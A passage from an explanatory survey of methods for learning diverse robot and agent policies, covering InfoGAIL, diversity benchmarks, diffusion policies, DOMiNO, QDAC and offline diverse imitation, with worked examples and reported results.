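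L_I(π, Q) = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c),

where τ is the trajectory and H(c) is the entropy of the code. L_I is a lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the trajectory, which is the amount one reveals about the other. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is log 2, or about 0.69. If Q always guesses correctly, L_I is 0.69. If the code makes no difference to the behaviour, Q can do no better than give each code a probability of one half, and L_I is zero. In practice, Q guesses from single state-action pairs, because whole trajectories of images would be too expensive to process.

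Li and colleagues tested InfoGAIL in a racing simulator where the policy's only inputs were camera images and a few readings such as speed. In one task, the human driver took a bend in either the inside or the outside lane. In the other, the driver passed a car on the left or the right. Each task used 80 demonstrations, each 100 frames long, and a code with two values.

By the end of training, the two codes produced clearly different paths in both tasks, with a few exceptions. Q also sorted the expert's state-action pairs by side, without having been given side labels. It was right for almost all of them on the bend and for 81.9% in the passing task, compared with 50% for guessing and 55.4% for k-means, a simple clustering method.

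Plain GAIL failed unexpectedly in the passing task when its car passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Li and colleagues attribute this to the discriminator, which evaluates one state-action pair at a time and so can fail to detect an odd trajectory, as it would at the patrol robot's junction.

The paper also reports that InfoGAIL's car travelled 1,227 units on average before a collision, compared with 914 for GAIL and 1,204 for the human driver. The researchers ran this comparison without the latent code, to test other changes such as an extra reward for driving faster, so it is not evidence that the code helps.

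The code has two weaknesses. First, the designer has to fix the codes' probabilities in advance. Suppose 90% of drivers pass on the left, but the two codes are equally likely. To match the drivers overall, the policy could always pass on the left under the first code, but it would then have to pass on the left 80% of the time under the second, so the codes would no longer separate the two sides.

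Second, the mutual-information term rewards any difference that Q can detect, however trivial. If one code makes the car brake slightly earlier and Q can detect this reliably, L_I reaches the same 0.69 as it does when the codes control the side. The discriminator keeps both versions close to the demonstrations, but nothing in the objective makes the codes correspond to the differences a person cares about.

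Many later robot policies also use a latent code but learn it with an encoder, a network that compresses each demonstrated action into a code. A penalty with strength β keeps the codes close to the distribution the robot draws them from when it acts. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the information the code holds about the action is at most a constant divided by β. Recovering 16 equally likely behaviours exactly requires log 16, or about 2.8, units of information, so a strong penalty can make exact recovery impossible. Datres and colleagues judge that the default β of 10 in ACT, a popular method of this type, is likely to produce a policy with only one behaviour.

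### Measuring behavioural variety

Success rates don't measure whether a learner has kept several behaviours, because a policy that always passes on the left can have a perfect score. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) therefore built D3IL in *Towards Diverse Behaviors*, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks whose possible behaviours they could list beforehand. Several people gave the demonstrations, with roughly the same number of demonstrations for each behaviour.

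| Task | Behaviours | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a line while avoiding six obstacles | 24 | 96 |
| Push a box into position | 2 | about 1,000 |
| Push two blocks to two targets | 4 | about 2,000 |
| Sort six blocks by colour | 20 | about 1,600 |
| Stack three blocks | 6 | about 1,000 |

Their first measure is behaviour entropy. Researchers run the policy many times, record the share π(β) of runs that show each behaviour β, and compute

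−Σ π(β) log π(β),

with the number of behaviours as the base of the logarithm. The result is 0 if the policy always does the same thing and 1 if it uses all the behaviours equally. A fairly high score can still hide large gaps. On the obstacle task, a policy that used only 12 of the 24 routes, in equal shares, would score 0.78.

Jia and colleagues point out another flaw in this measure. A deterministic policy that goes left from half the starting states and right from the other half scores 1, although it always goes the same way from any one state. Their second measure, conditional behaviour entropy, repeats the calculation for each starting state and averages the results, so the deterministic policy scores 0. This measure is more useful for a robot that needs a second route when the first is closed. Neither measure accounts for quality, so the benchmark also reports success rates.

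### Diffusion policies

Since about 2023, many robot learners have used generative policies. A diffusion policy starts with random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by what the robot sees, until an action remains. A flow policy is similar, but it learns a velocity that carries the noise towards an action. Different noise can lead to different actions, so a robot using these policies can pass an obstacle on either side without averaging the two routes. The policies usually produce a short sequence of actions at once, which helps the robot stay with one choice for a while.

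Diffusion and flow-matching policies can still lose behaviours. *IMLE Policy* (2025) reports a comparison in which a diffusion policy favoured one behaviour when it was close to an edge, and flow matching blended the behaviours into averaged paths.

Datres and colleagues explain part of the difficulty. Suppose the noise is a single number, and the policy passes on the left when it is negative and on the right when it is positive. A smooth function from noise to path can't jump from left to right, so some values near zero must produce a path through the middle. The steeper the function, the narrower this range of values. They prove that the function's steepness, relative to the distance between behaviours, limits how many well-separated behaviours a policy can produce, each with at least a given probability.

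They tested a flow policy on four navigation tasks. On the tasks with two and four routes, it learned a steep function and succeeded in 100% and 99% of runs. On the two tasks with 16 routes, the function was much less steep, and the policy succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. It still covered all 16 routes in one and 15 in the other, so a policy can be diverse and fail most of the time. A regression policy, which predicts a single average action, failed every run on all four tasks.

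*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) changes how training assigns noise to actions, so that the robot uses suppressed behaviours more often. In simulated tasks with two behaviours, success hardly changed. On a real robot, where the new policy used the two hands equally often, success fell from 75% to 60% when it put fruit on a plate and from 100% to 90% when it put a can in a bin. Success fell by less on tasks with four behaviours, and the paper attributes that drop mainly to the restored behaviours. A learner may have dropped a behaviour because it performed it badly, in which case restoring it adds variety but lowers quality.

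### Does variety explain their success?

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) dispute the common view that generative policies succeed because they can capture several behaviours. In *Much Ado About Noising*, they compared flow policies with regression policies on 28 benchmarks and gave both the same network designs, which most earlier comparisons had not done. The flow policies led by more than 5% only on a handful of high-precision tasks, such as inserting a part.

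Their most direct test replaced the flow policy's random action with the average of 64 sampled actions. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, averaging should have made it crash. Success fell only from 97% to 95% on Push-T (pushing a T-shaped block), from 99% to 97% on a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% on a tool-hanging task.

They also trained both kinds of policy on demonstrations from a deterministic expert. Flow policies still succeeded more often, at 72% against 64%. With the original human demonstrations, the figures were 78% and 58%. Pan and colleagues conclude that capturing several behaviours can't explain the whole difference. But the gap shrank from 20 points to 8, so variety in the human data may explain some of it, as they acknowledge.

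Their explanation is that generative policies refine each action in several steps, and that training adds noise and corrects every step. A policy with two such steps that was not trained to learn a distribution matched the flow policies. On the hardest of the four LIBERO task sets they report, it succeeded 82.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for the better regression policy.

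In the kitchen task, deterministic policies completed the jobs in about as many different orders as the flow policy. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policies switch between orders in response to small differences in what the robot sees. D3IL's second measure can detect this case, since a policy can vary its behaviour across starting positions while always behaving the same way from each one.

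Datres and colleagues estimated from the demonstrations how many distinct action sequences follow nearly identical observations. The estimate was accurate on the four navigation tasks, where they knew the true number. On five standard simulation benchmarks, including Push-T and the kitchen task, it ranged from 1.00 to 1.23, so most situations in the data had only one behaviour to learn.

They then recorded a surgical robot grasping tissue in two different ways. With a long enough action sequence, the estimate rose to 2.27, and the regression policy averaged the two grasps and never succeeded. Another policy, which had collapsed to one grasp during training, still succeeded in 85% of attempts. This supports Ke and colleagues' view that a robot can do a task well with one behaviour as long as it doesn't blend two. It also means strong results on the standard benchmarks are poor evidence that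 a learner can return several behaviours.

### Only what the experts did

All these methods depend on the variety in their demonstrations. The reward learned from one cluster of demonstrations can guide a car along a road that isn't in the data, but the car's driving style will still come from the data. The quality of each style also depends on the demonstrators, because a method that separates behaviours accurately will keep the bad ones.

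If every driver passed the van on the left, two latent codes could only separate different kinds of left-hand pass, perhaps by speed or distance from the van. A policy that matched those drivers perfectly would never pass on the right, even if that side were just as safe.

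## 2021 and 2022: from worst-case rewards to explicit diversity objectives

A search that doesn't use demonstrations isn't limited to what the experts did. In 2021 and 2022, Tom Zahavy, the first author of the 2020 Frank-Wolfe paper, and a changing group of colleagues at DeepMind removed the expert demonstrations from apprenticeship learning and used the same mathematics to search for several policies. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a given reward. Their first method prepared for the worst-case reward and was supposed to produce varied policies as a side effect. Four months later they proved that it doesn't always do so, and they began to reward policies directly for differing from one another.

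### Preparing for the worst reward

In February 2021, Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues asked in *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* which policies an agent should learn before it finds out its task. The agent knows the features φ and that the reward will be a weighted sum w·φ, with w of length at most 1. Once it learns w, it runs whichever policy in its set has the highest value. They call this rule a set-max policy.

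The paper writes ψ for a normalised version of the feature expectations, which is the discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, so that every entry lies between 0 and 1. For a set of n policies, the worst-case value is

min over w of max over i of w·ψ_i.

The aim is to find the n policies that maximize this number. This is a max-min-max problem, in which we choose the set of policies, an adversary then chooses the reward, and the agent chooses a policy from the set.

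Searching over all possible sets is too hard, so the program builds one set step by step:

1. Draw a random reward and train a policy for it.
2. Find the weights w under which the current set does worst.
3. Train a new policy for those weights.
4. If the new policy earns more under w than every policy in the set, add it and go back to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Step 2 is the 2004 max-margin step with the expert's feature expectations replaced by zero. The original step maximized the expert's lead over the policies in the list.

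Suppose the guard robot has only two posts, the front door at (1, 0) and the back door at (0, 1), and the search starts with the front door. The worst reward is (−1, 0), which penalises guarding that door, and the set earns −1. The back door earns 0 under this reward, so the program adds it. With both policies in the set, the worst reward is (−0.707, −0.707), which penalises both doors equally. Either post now earns −0.707, so no new policy can improve on that and the search stops with two policies.

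Zahavy and colleagues prove that each added policy strictly increases the worst-case value, and that when the search stops, no single further policy would raise it. The proof uses the fact that each set has exactly one worst reward. If adding a policy left the worst-case value unchanged, the worst reward for the larger set would also be a worst reward for the smaller one, so both sets would have the same worst reward. But the program added the new policy because it beats the old value under that reward, so the worst-case value would have increased, contradicting the assumption.

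### Evidence that the sets were diverse

The first test used a 10 by 10 grid containing four kinds of item. Each square had one of five features, one for each kind of item and one for "no item". The program trained each policy for 500,000 steps and used another 500,000 to estimate its feature expectations.

When exactly one feature is active at a time, the entries of ψ sum to 1, and the paper proves that no set can have a worst-case value above −1/√d, where d is the number of features. With five features, this limit is about −0.447, and the program reached it in three rounds.

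The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones that chose rewards one feature at a time or at random. They scored each set of policies by its average value under 500 random test rewards, a measure the method wasn't designed to maximise. Planning for the worst case gave a more useful small set, reaching an average of 0.1 with four policies, while the other two methods needed seven and nine.

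The second test used six simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of control problems. The researchers trained each policy for two million steps, using a weighted sum of the body's measurements, such as positions and velocities, as the reward instead of the suite's own rewards for tasks such as walking. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The worst-case value rose with each round. The policies for the two-legged walker and the other complex bodies produced several ways of moving and some still postures that the paper labels "yoga poses".

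Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the sets were diverse, based on a chart of the policies' feature expectations and pictures of the movements. They chose the seed with the most active policies for the chart, so it shows the method at its most varied. They did not test whether the policies were good at any task a person might set, and a yoga pose may be optimal for a reward that nobody wants.

A policy is active if no other policy in the set does better under the set's worst-case reward. The paper proves that discarding all the inactive policies does not lower the set's worst-case value. The optimal sets contained only a few active policies, so most of the policies in a large set did not raise that value.

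An appendix compares the method with apprenticeship learning. It describes the policies in the 2004 mixture as similar to the expert and not diverse from one another, and adds that apprenticeship learning returns a single policy if the expert's feature expectations are known exactly. The second claim holds for an expert at a corner of the feature-expectation polytope, but not for the guard robot's expert, who divides her nights between two doors.

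### Why one policy is enough

In June 2021, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues found a flaw in the idea that robustness leads to variety (*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*). "Successor features" is another name for ψ.

They first showed that the February procedure is a "fully corrective" version of the Frank-Wolfe method for minimising the length of ψ, which recomputes the best average of all the corners found so far in each round. The worst reward for a set of policies points directly opposite ψ̂, the shortest vector that an average of those policies can reach. The Frank-Wolfe method's next reward is −ψ̂, which differs from the worst reward only in scale, so both procedures train the same policy.

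This contradicts the February appendix, which found no direct connection between the policies from the two processes. The procedure is apprenticeship learning from an imaginary expert whose features are all zero, so it also converges fast, needing on the order of log(1/ε) rounds to reach an error of ε.

It also inherits a single-policy solution. The proof has four steps:

1. The best policy in a set can't beat the best of all policies, so no set has a worst-case value above min over w of max over π of w·ψ(π).
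2. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of the minimum and the maximum doesn't matter here, so this limit equals max over π of min over w of w·ψ(π).
3. For a fixed policy, the worst w of length 1 points directly away from ψ(π), and the policy earns −‖ψ(π)‖. The limit is therefore minus the length of the shortest ψ that any policy has.
4. The policy with the shortest ψ reaches this limit alone.

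For the guard robot with two posts, that policy chooses a post by tossing a fair coin each night. Its average is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.707, so its worst-case value is −0.707, the same as for the pair of fixed policies. But the pair is clearly more useful, because if only the front door matters, a robot with both policies can stay there every night and earn 1, while the coin-tosser earns 0.5. The objective does not measure this advantage because it includes only the worst reward, under which the two doors are equally bad.

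If the robot can also stay in the charging dock, at (0, 0), the shortest ψ has length zero. The optimal set for the worst case then needs only one policy, which is to never leave the dock, because that policy gets zero under every reward and so never gets a negative value.

The proof fails if the agent may use only deterministic policies. The minimax theorem requires a convex set of points, and stochastic policies fill the polytope, while deterministic ones may supply only its corners. The guard robot then has no policy at (0.5, 0.5). The policy for either door alone has a worst-case value of −1, so the robot needs both policies to reach −0.707. The paper's authors preferred stochastic policies because the best solution to a constrained problem may have to be random and such policies are standard for controlling simulated bodies.

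In the gridworld, the set reached the limit of −0.447, but so would a single policy that visited all five kinds of square equally often. The theorem on averaged occupancy measures implies that a stationary policy with the same average as the set's best mixture must exist. The February paper had noted that apprenticeship learning without an expert leads to such an evenly spread policy and had called it "diverse", but this is diversity within one random policy rather than a choice between several policies.

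*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also supports the point. It considers an agent that faces the worst reward in a convex, closed and bounded set. One stationary policy is optimal even though the agent can remember every reward it has received. If the set isn't convex, the agent may need to change its behaviour in response to those rewards.

In practice, the February procedure often returned several policies because it started from one that wasn't optimal and then added others. The list returned by the 2004 algorithm also depends on where the search begins. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the single-policy result explains why the optimal sets had so few active members.

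### Making each policy differ from the last

The June paper proposed a new method, Diverse Successive Policies, which separates quality from difference. It assumes that the designer can supply a reward for the task, r_e, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a first policy to maximise r_e, and record its value v*.
2. Compute a diversity reward from the feature expectations of the policies found so far.
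3. Train a new policy to maximise the diversity reward while still earning at least αv* on the task.
4. Add it to the set and go back to step 2.

With α = 0.9, every new policy must achieve at least 90% of the first policy's value. This expresses the demanding sense of diversity as an optimisation problem. Here ψ is a long-run average instead of a discounted one because the researchers found that discounting put too much weight on the start of a movement.

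They tried two new diversity rewards, Average and Min. Average penalises each feature in proportion to its average expected value across the earlier policies. Min scores the current state against each earlier policy separately and uses the lowest score, so the new policy has to move away from whichever earlier policy it most resembles. Under Average, two earlier policies with opposite feature expectations cancel each other out, a weakness that Min avoids.

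The researchers also tested the February robustness reward and a discrimination reward. The second is based on DIAYN, a 2018 method that rewards a policy for visiting states that let a classifier tell it apart from the others. They proved that this objective is convex in the policy's occupancy measure. Maximising a convex function can end at a solution that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists, so the amount of variety depends on the starting point.

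They trained eight policies in sequence, each for a million steps. With the Min reward, the simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg with the other raised forwards or backwards, with its legs spread, and while stamping. A simulated dog learned several ways to stand on three legs, but without a diversity reward it always stood on all four. In both walker tasks, standing and walking, all but one of the policies met the 90% requirement.

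The robustness reward produced some variety at first, but none after about three policies. This is consistent with the theory, because once the set's average reaches the shortest possible ψ, adding policies cannot improve the objective.

These comparisons are weak evidence about which reward works best, because the researchers judged diversity only by eye, from videos and composite images, and didn't repeat the experiments with different random seeds. They argued that the field had no agreed measure of diversity. The results do show that a body can have several quite different near-optimal policies, and that a program can find them without demonstrations.

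### Convex objectives

In the same month, *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) gave a general account of problems such as apprenticeship learning, in which the goal isn't to maximise one fixed reward. In a convex Markov decision process, the learner minimises a convex function f of its occupancy measure. In apprenticeship learning, f is the distance to the expert.

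They turn such a problem into a game between two players. One chooses policies, and the other chooses the cost of each state and action, which is the negative of its reward. In one version of the game, the reward in each round is the negative gradient of f at the average occupancy measure so far. For apprenticeship learning, this gives a reward like the one in Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

When f is convex, the average occupancy measure of the policies converges to the best possible one. As with the 2004 mixture, this guarantee does not cover the individual policies.

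### DOMiNO: apprenticeship learning in reverse

*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) used these techniques to make policies differ from one another. DOMiNO, short for Diversity Optimization Maintaining Near Optimality, trains all its policies together in one neural network. It draws one policy at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, as in the 2004 lottery and InfoGAIL.

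The first of its two diversity objectives is

max over all n policies of ½ Σ_i min over j ≠ i of ‖ψ_i − ψ_j‖².

For each policy, this takes the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. The gradient gives policy i the reward

r_d(s, a) = φ(s, a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j*),

where j* is the nearest neighbour. Abbeel and Ng's reward pulls the learner towards the expert. DOMiNO's reward is positive for features that policy i already has more of than its neighbour, so it increases the difference. The researchers describe it as the 2004 reward with the opposite sign.

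Suppose the guard robot earns task reward for watching either door but none at the dock, and DOMiNO is training two policies. The first spends 55% of its nights at the front door and 45% at the back, and the second does the reverse. The difference between them is (0.1, −0.1), so the first policy gets a small diversity reward for the front door and a small penalty for the back, while the second gets the opposite. The first moves towards the front door and the second towards the back, and the rewards grow as the policies separate.

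If the designer asks for a third policy, the best remaining option is to choose between the two doors at random, because the first two policies already use one door each. This third policy lies 0.707 from each of the others. If it also spends one night in ten in the dock, the distance grows slightly, to 0.711, and it still earns 90% of the best value. So when DOMiNO is asked for more policies than a task has distinct solutions, it can add a blend of the existing ones or use up the permitted loss of quality.

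The reward also depends on the features. The hospital robot's policies earn no reward for taking different corridors, because the features don't distinguish the two corridors. In the experiments, the features were usually the positions and velocities of the body's joints. The researchers also tried features the network had learned, and the policies were about as far apart as with the joint features by either measure.

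### Controlling distance and quality

The second objective lets the designer set how far apart the policies should be. It borrows from the Van der Waals forces between atoms, which repel at short distances and attract at longer ones. If ℓ_i is policy i's distance to its nearest neighbour and ℓ₀ is the chosen distance, the objective is

Σ_i (0.5 ℓ_i² − 0.2 ℓ_i⁵/ℓ₀³),

and the reward is

r_d(s, a) = (1 − (ℓ_i/ℓ₀)³) φ(s, a)·(ψ_i − ψ_j*).

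At half the chosen distance, the factor in front is 0.875, so the policies repel each other almost at full strength. At the chosen distance, the factor is zero, so the policy is trained only on the task. At twice the distance, it is −7, which pulls the two policies back together.

DOMiNO enforces near-optimality with a Lagrange multiplier, a number μ_i that sets the balance for each policy. The policy learns from the combined reward

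σ(μ_i) r_e + (1 − σ(μ_i)) r_d,

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the policy earns less than α times the best value, μ_i rises and the task counts for more. If it earns more than that, μ_i falls and difference counts for more. The first policy receives only the task reward, and its value serves as the estimate of the best value. The 90% is therefore relative to what the program has managed to learn, so a poor first policy lowers the standard for all the others.

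A simpler approach would add the two rewards with fixed weights. In the experiments, small changes in the weights abruptly turned a diverse set of poor policies into a set of good policies that were all alike. With the multiplier, the balance between diversity and performance changed smoothly with α.

On the walker's standing task, Zahavy and colleagues trained ten policies with α = 0.9 and again found several ways to stand that earned high rewards. This time they also measured diversity, as the distance from each policy to its nearest neighbour, and repeated the tests with five seeds. The task reward stayed roughly the same as policies were added to the set. Lower values of α usually let the policies be farther apart. With the second objective, α and ℓ₀ controlled quality and distance almost independently.

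The walking task was an exception, because lowering α didn't always increase diversity there. The researchers suggest that there may be more ways to walk well than to "half walk", which is less stable. They also think the multiplier tends to find policies that only just meet the requirement.

This is better evidence than the videos of 2021, but success is measured by the same distance that the program maximises, so it confirms only that DOMiNO can solve the problem it was given. Someone still has to look at the policies to tell whether they would look to a person like ten ways of standing or four.

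### A guarantee that doesn't carry over

The convergence guarantee for convex problems doesn't apply to DOMiNO, because maximising the distance to a fixed point, unlike minimising it, isn't a convex problem.

Suppose one guard-robot policy is fixed at 40% of nights at the front door and the rest at the back, and there is a second policy whose split can vary. If the second policy is trained to match the first, it reaches 40% from any starting point, but if it is trained to move away, the result depends on where it starts. From 50% it moves up to 100%, 60 points from the first policy. From 30% it moves down to zero, only 40 points away, and stays there because every small step back would bring it closer to the first policy.

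Zahavy and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments instead. They point out that training neural networks is also a non-convex problem, and that researchers use methods designed for convex problems there too. The comparison is fair, but a designer can't tell from the theory whether a set is as diverse as it could be. If DOMiNO returns ten similar policies, the task may have only one good solution, or the search may have stopped too early.

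### Do varied policies help when conditions change?

The strongest practical argument for a diverse set is that one policy may still work when another fails. DOMiNO tested this on the walker by training ten policies under normal conditions and then changing the walker's body or surroundings. Four of the changes came from an existing test suite. In the fifth, the first two joints repeatedly stopped responding for a time.

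In each changed environment, the researchers ran every policy for ten episodes, chose the one with the highest reward and measured it over 40 more. They compared the result with a single policy trained only on the task. For small changes, DOMiNO did about as well as the single policy. For larger ones, its reward was between 1.5 and 2 times as high, although it fell too. They repeated the test with 20 training seeds.

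In a control experiment, ten policies trained only on the task reward did no better than one, because all ten were much the same. The diverse set's gain therefore came from the differences between its policies, not from having ten attempts.

To gain this advantage, DOMiNO used 100 trial episodes in the changed environment to choose a policy, while the single policy needed none. In a further test, about 30 episodes in total were enough to beat the single policy. Running these trials may be acceptable in a simulator, but a real robot could fall over in many of them.

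The comparison with SMERL, a method from 2020, was closer. SMERL always rewards the task and adds a diversity reward only when a policy is near-optimal. It uses a fixed weight for the diversity reward, and a weight that worked for a set of ten policies produced no diversity at other set sizes. With a different weight, though, SMERL did about as well as DOMiNO in the changed environments. Both used DOMiNO's diversity reward, so the test compared two ways of balancing quality and diversity. The paper doesn't claim that DOMiNO beats earlier methods overall.

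### Comparisons by other researchers

*Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) compares DOMiNO with its own method, QDAC. QDAC belongs to quality-diversity research, which looks for collections of different solutions that each perform well. DOMiNO determines automatically how its policies differ, whereas a QDAC user chooses the features and can ask for a particular behaviour z. For a two-legged robot, z = (0.1, 0.6) might mean that one foot touches the ground 10% of the time and the other 60%.

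QDAC trains one policy that takes z as an input. The policy maximises

(1 − λ)V − λ‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖,

where V is the expected task reward and the second term is the distance from the requested behaviour. A Lagrange multiplier λ rises when the policy misses z by more than a set tolerance and falls when it doesn't.

This reverses the roles in DOMiNO, which requires quality and maximises difference, because QDAC requires a given behaviour and maximises quality. A QDAC policy may therefore perform a useless behaviour as well as possible. In one test, a robot had to run at every velocity in a range while the task rewarded it for running forwards, and QDAC learned to run backwards on request. That is impressive control, but running backwards isn't a near-optimal policy for that task.

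Grillotti and colleagues couldn't compare the two methods on diversity, because their main measure is how accurately a policy carries out a requested behaviour, and DOMiNO has no way to request one. They compared the methods only under new conditions, with ten repetitions. PPGA and DCG-ME in the table are quality-diversity methods that evolve populations of policies.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid jumping hurdles | A version of QDAC that learns a model of the world did best |
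| Humanoid with a failing knee motor | PPGA did best, but QDAC kept walking with no control of the knee |
| Four-legged "ant" in altered gravity | PPGA and DOMiNO did slightly better than the model-based QDAC, and plain QDAC failed to adapt |
| Walker on surfaces with altered friction | PPGA and DCG-ME did slightly better than QDAC, which beat the rest |
| Ant getting round a wall | QDAC did best |

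No method was best on every test. The methods also use different underlying learning algorithms, so the table can't show how much of each method's result comes from how it defines diversity.

Later work suggests that DOMiNO needs careful tuning and initialization. *Trajectory First* (2025), a study of simulated robot tasks such as pushing a cube, used DOMiNO as a baseline and tuned it separately. DOMiNO normally starts with the same estimated feature averages for every policy, but the study got better results by taking each policy's starting estimate from an example trajectory. This is to be expected of a non-convex search, whose result can depend on where it starts.

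*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for an ice hockey video game, is more critical of DOMiNO. It cites work by Leon and colleagues, who found that DOMiNO fails to learn diverse behaviours in complex environments. They also found that training can be unstable, because the program learns the feature expectations at the same time as the policies that determine them. The hockey study adds that a setting such as α is hard for people outside the field to interpret, although the DOMiNO paper presented α as an advantage.

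*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also pushes policies apart, but it accounts for their quality when setting the strength of the push. Like QDAC, it measures difference with behaviour descriptions that the designer supplies.

### The need for a known reward

All these methods need someone to supply a reward. The February method can train without one, but its agent needs the reward to choose a policy from the set. Diverse Successive Policies, DOMiNO and QDAC need the task reward throughout training, whereas apprenticeship learning doesn't require a designer to supply one.

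A designer could first learn the reward from demonstrations, but more than one reward can fit them, and the one chosen would determine the set of policies. Suppose DOMiNO trains two policies for the hospital robot with α = 0.9, using a reward learned from the expert who always takes the north corridor. Under weights of (0.5, −0.5), one policy can use the ward and the other a corridor. Weights of (0.1, −0.9) fit the expert equally well, but under them both policies must rely almost entirely on the corridors, and the diversity reward doesn't distinguish one corridor from the other.

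## From 2023: imitating an expert in several different ways

DOMiNO needs a task reward, which demonstrations don't include, so two research groups have looked for other ways to get a varied set of policies from demonstrations. A group based mainly in Tübingen required every policy to stay close to the expert. A group based mainly in Singapore learned a reward from a few demonstrations and used it to search for behaviours the demonstrations didn't show.

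### Closeness to the expert as the requirement

Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, replaced DOMiNO's minimum task reward with a limit on how far each policy may stray from the expert. Their method, Diverse Offline Imitation (DOI), trains a fixed number of policies, which they call skills. It aims for

max I(S; Z) subject to KL(d_z ‖ d_E) ≤ ε for every skill z.

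Here d_z(s) is the discounted share of time that skill z spends in state s, and d_E(s) is the same share for the expert. I(S; Z) is the mutual information between the state and the skill, similar to the term InfoGAIL uses for its latent codes.

The limit uses the reverse KL divergence, so a skill may leave out things the expert does. Suppose the guard robot's expert spends half her nights at each door. A skill that always guards the front door has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. With ε at 0.7, one skill can therefore always guard the front door and another always guard the back. With ε at 0.3, each skill can spend at most about 87% of its nights at either door.

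If a skill spent one night in a thousand in the hall, where the expert never goes, its divergence from the expert would be infinite. Taken literally, the limit therefore lets skills specialise in parts of the expert's behaviour but not add to it. DOI is less strict in practice, because its estimates are always finite and the designer chooses which parts of the state to compare.

### The role of duality

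DOI learns from two sets of recordings and never runs its skills during training. One set contains the expert's states without her actions, and the other contains states and actions from many behaviours, including useless ones. Both the mutual information and the divergence are hard to estimate because they depend on how often a skill would visit each state, which the program can't observe without running the skill.

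Duality gets around this. For a fixed reward R, each skill needs the occupancy measure d that maximises

E_d[R(s, a)] − KL(d ‖ d_O),

where d_O is the occupancy measure of the second set of recordings. The measure d must also satisfy the bookkeeping rule from the 2008 linear program. Attaching a multiplier V(s) to each state's rule turns this into a different problem with the same optimal value, which is to minimise

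(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + log E_{d_O}[exp(R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s))]

over V, where s₀ is a starting state and V(s′) stands for the expected value of the next state. The program can estimate both averages from recordings, so it no longer needs to know d in advance.

The best V then gives every recorded step a weight, η(s, a) = d(s, a)/d_O(s, a), which is proportional to exp(R(s, a) + γV(s′) − V(s)). If that exponent is higher by 1, the step counts about 2.7 times as much. With these weights, the program can treat the old recordings as a sample of what the skill would do. DOI repeats three stages:

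1. For each skill, find V and the weights, and train a policy to copy the recorded actions in proportion to their weights.
2. Train a discriminator q(z|s) on the weighted recordings to guess the skill from the state.
3. Estimate each skill's divergence from the expert and adjust its multiplier μ_z.

The reward in the first stage is

(1 − σ(μ_z)) log(|Z| q(z|s)) / |Z| + σ(μ_z) log η_E(s, a),

where |Z| is the number of skills and σ(μ_z) balances the two parts in the same way as in DOMiNO. The weights η_E come from SMODICE, an earlier algorithm that fits a single policy to the expert's states. Comparing skills with the SMODICE policy's states and actions is simpler than using the expert's states alone, but Vlastelica and colleagues acknowledge that it ties the skills to one particular way of imitating her.

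### Results on a four-legged robot

The main tests used Solo12, a small four-legged robot. The simulated expert walked forwards at 1 metre per second with its body at a middle height. Expert demonstrations were plentiful, with 4,000 recordings of 250 steps each. The second dataset was the same size and came from five skills at several stages of training. More than half of it was nearly random movement. The researchers also mixed in some of the expert's recordings, unlabelled, as one part in 160.

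Raising ε made the skills differ more. With these skills, the robot walked about as fast as the expert but held its body at different heights. Without the diversity reward, the skills became almost identical. The researchers also ran the policies on a real Solo12. The paper shows pictures of it walking low, at middle height and high, but gives no measurements from those runs.

The second dataset came from DOMiNiC, a related program that had trained the robot to move in varied ways with a known reward. DOI recovered some of that variety from the recordings, including the low and high walks, which the expert hadn't demonstrated.

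In another task, the simulated robot had to reach a target behind a box 20 centimetres high. The expert recordings included climbing over the box and going round either side. The researchers then made the box taller. With the single SMODICE policy, the robot tended to climb and often got stuck in front of the box. With one of three DOI skills, it reliably went round to the left. With another, it kept trying to climb, so a user would still have to test the skills and choose one. The researchers fixed σ(μ_z) at 0.5 here, so the program didn't enforce a limit on the divergence.

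Even an enforced limit guarantees little about quality. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average rewards of two policies whose divergence is ε differ by at most √(ε/2). This bound is 0.5 when ε is 0.5, but it reaches 1 when ε is 2 and so guarantees nothing. The walking experiments used values up to 4. In one supplementary test, with 200 expert recordings mixed into the data, the skills' average return was 98 when ε was 0, 75 when it was 0.5, and less than 3 when it was 1. Vlastelica and colleagues suggest limiting the loss of value directly, but that would again require a known reward.

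### Diversity without a discriminator

DOI's discriminator tended to collapse and give every skill the same probability, which removed the reward for being different. Three of the four DOI researchers, Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025), tried to fix this in *Dual-Force* by replacing the mutual information with DOMiNO's Van der Waals objective, which sets how far apart the skills' average features should be. Dual-Force computes those averages, ψ, from the step weights it already has, by averaging η(s, a)φ(s) over the recordings, so it needs no discriminator.

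The duality argument assumes a fixed R, but the diversity reward and the multipliers change in every round. The other change in Dual-Force addresses this by giving the policy and V a short code for the current reward, produced by a network pretrained on many other reward functions. The program stores each code and can later use it to recover the matching skill, so the designer doesn't have to fix the number of skills in advance.

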